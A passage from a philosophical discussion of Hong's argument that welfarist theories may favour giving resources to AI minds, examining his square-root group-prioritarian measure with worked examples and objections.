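A strict *person-affecting* view avoids step 1 because it holds that one world is better than another only if it is better for someone. The new minds are no better off than if they had never existed, so creating them does not make the world better. But on Hong's account, replacing humans would not make the world worse either, because the two worlds could not be compared. The claim in his abstract that every existing welfarist theory recommends giving everything to AI is therefore slightly too strong.

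An externalist who agrees with Parfit about close ties will reject consequentialism, and one who agrees with Cohen need not accept welfarism. Hong accepts that there may be reasons of both kinds to keep humanity. He wants a defence that welfarist consequentialists can also accept, partly because it could be dangerous if they concluded that replacement was obligatory. He also sets aside doubts about whether AI systems can have well-being, since the case for keeping humanity would be much easier to make if they couldn't.

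### Sharing resources between groups

Hong's solution is to give priority to badly off groups, and not just to badly off individuals. We work out each group's total well-being, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and add the results:

> goodness of the world = √(total well-being of AI) + √(total well-being of humans)

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 10 units of well-being if we give it to AI and 1 if we give it to humans. The table compares four ways of dividing the resources.

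| Resources for humans | Resources for AI | Total well-being | Hong's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| 9 | 91 | 919 | 33.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 550 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Someone who maximises total well-being will leave humans nothing, but on Hong's measure the best whole-number division gives them 9 units. The first unit for humans raises the square root of their well-being from 0 to 1 and lowers AI's by only about 0.16. Each further unit adds less for humans, and a tenth would add 0.162 while taking 0.166 from AI. If units can be divided, the best share for humans is 100/11, or about 9.1.

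If AI gains *k* times as much from each unit as humans do, the human share is 1/(*k* + 1). Hong's example uses the same formula with AI that is a thousand times as efficient as humans, which gives humans about 0.1 per cent. That would be an enormous amount of the universe's resources, but if only the Earth's land were being divided, it would be an area about the size of Bangladesh.

The result depends heavily on the function. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, the best division is 50 units each, no matter how efficient AI is. Hong does not say which function is right, and wanting to save a decent share for humanity is a weak reason to choose one.

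How we divide everyone into groups also matters. If every individual is a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AI belong to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Either way, humans get nothing. Hong suggests dividing groups by features that help to explain vast differences in well-being, as the difference between humans and AI would. But there might be many kinds of AI. If there were ten kinds, and each was a separate group that gained 10 units of well-being from each unit of resources, the square-root rule would leave humans about 1 unit instead of 9.

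One of two other objections Hong considers is that we would have to study history before deciding whom to help. If ancient Egyptians had extremely good lives, a modern Egyptian might have a weaker claim to a chocolate bar than an equally well-off foreigner. Hong accepts this, because he thinks past oppression can give a group a claim to reparations even after its members have caught up.

The other is more serious. Suppose there are a few very well-off royals and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living. Because there are so many poor people, their total well-being may be greater than the royals'. Hong's theory could then imply that we should create one more royal, with a life that is just okay, rather than double the well-being of every poor person. Hong suggests that a different way of measuring a group's well-being might prevent this, but he is also prepared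 to accept this result for the sake of human survival. A theory meant to help disadvantaged groups should not have this result.

Finally, Hong has to avoid implying that people can improve the world just by creating new groups. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of well-being oppresses its bald members very slightly, so that they become a separate group. Two groups with about 500 units each would together score 44.7 on the square-root measure, compared with 31.6 for the undivided society. Hong avoids this absurd result by denying that we can compare worlds that contain different groups. The oppression then doesn't make the world better, but he admits that it doesn't make it worse either.

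The same rule means that a world with both humans and AI would be neither better nor worse than a world with humans alone. On Hong's view, we therefore have no reason to create these artificial minds, but should share resources with them once they exist.
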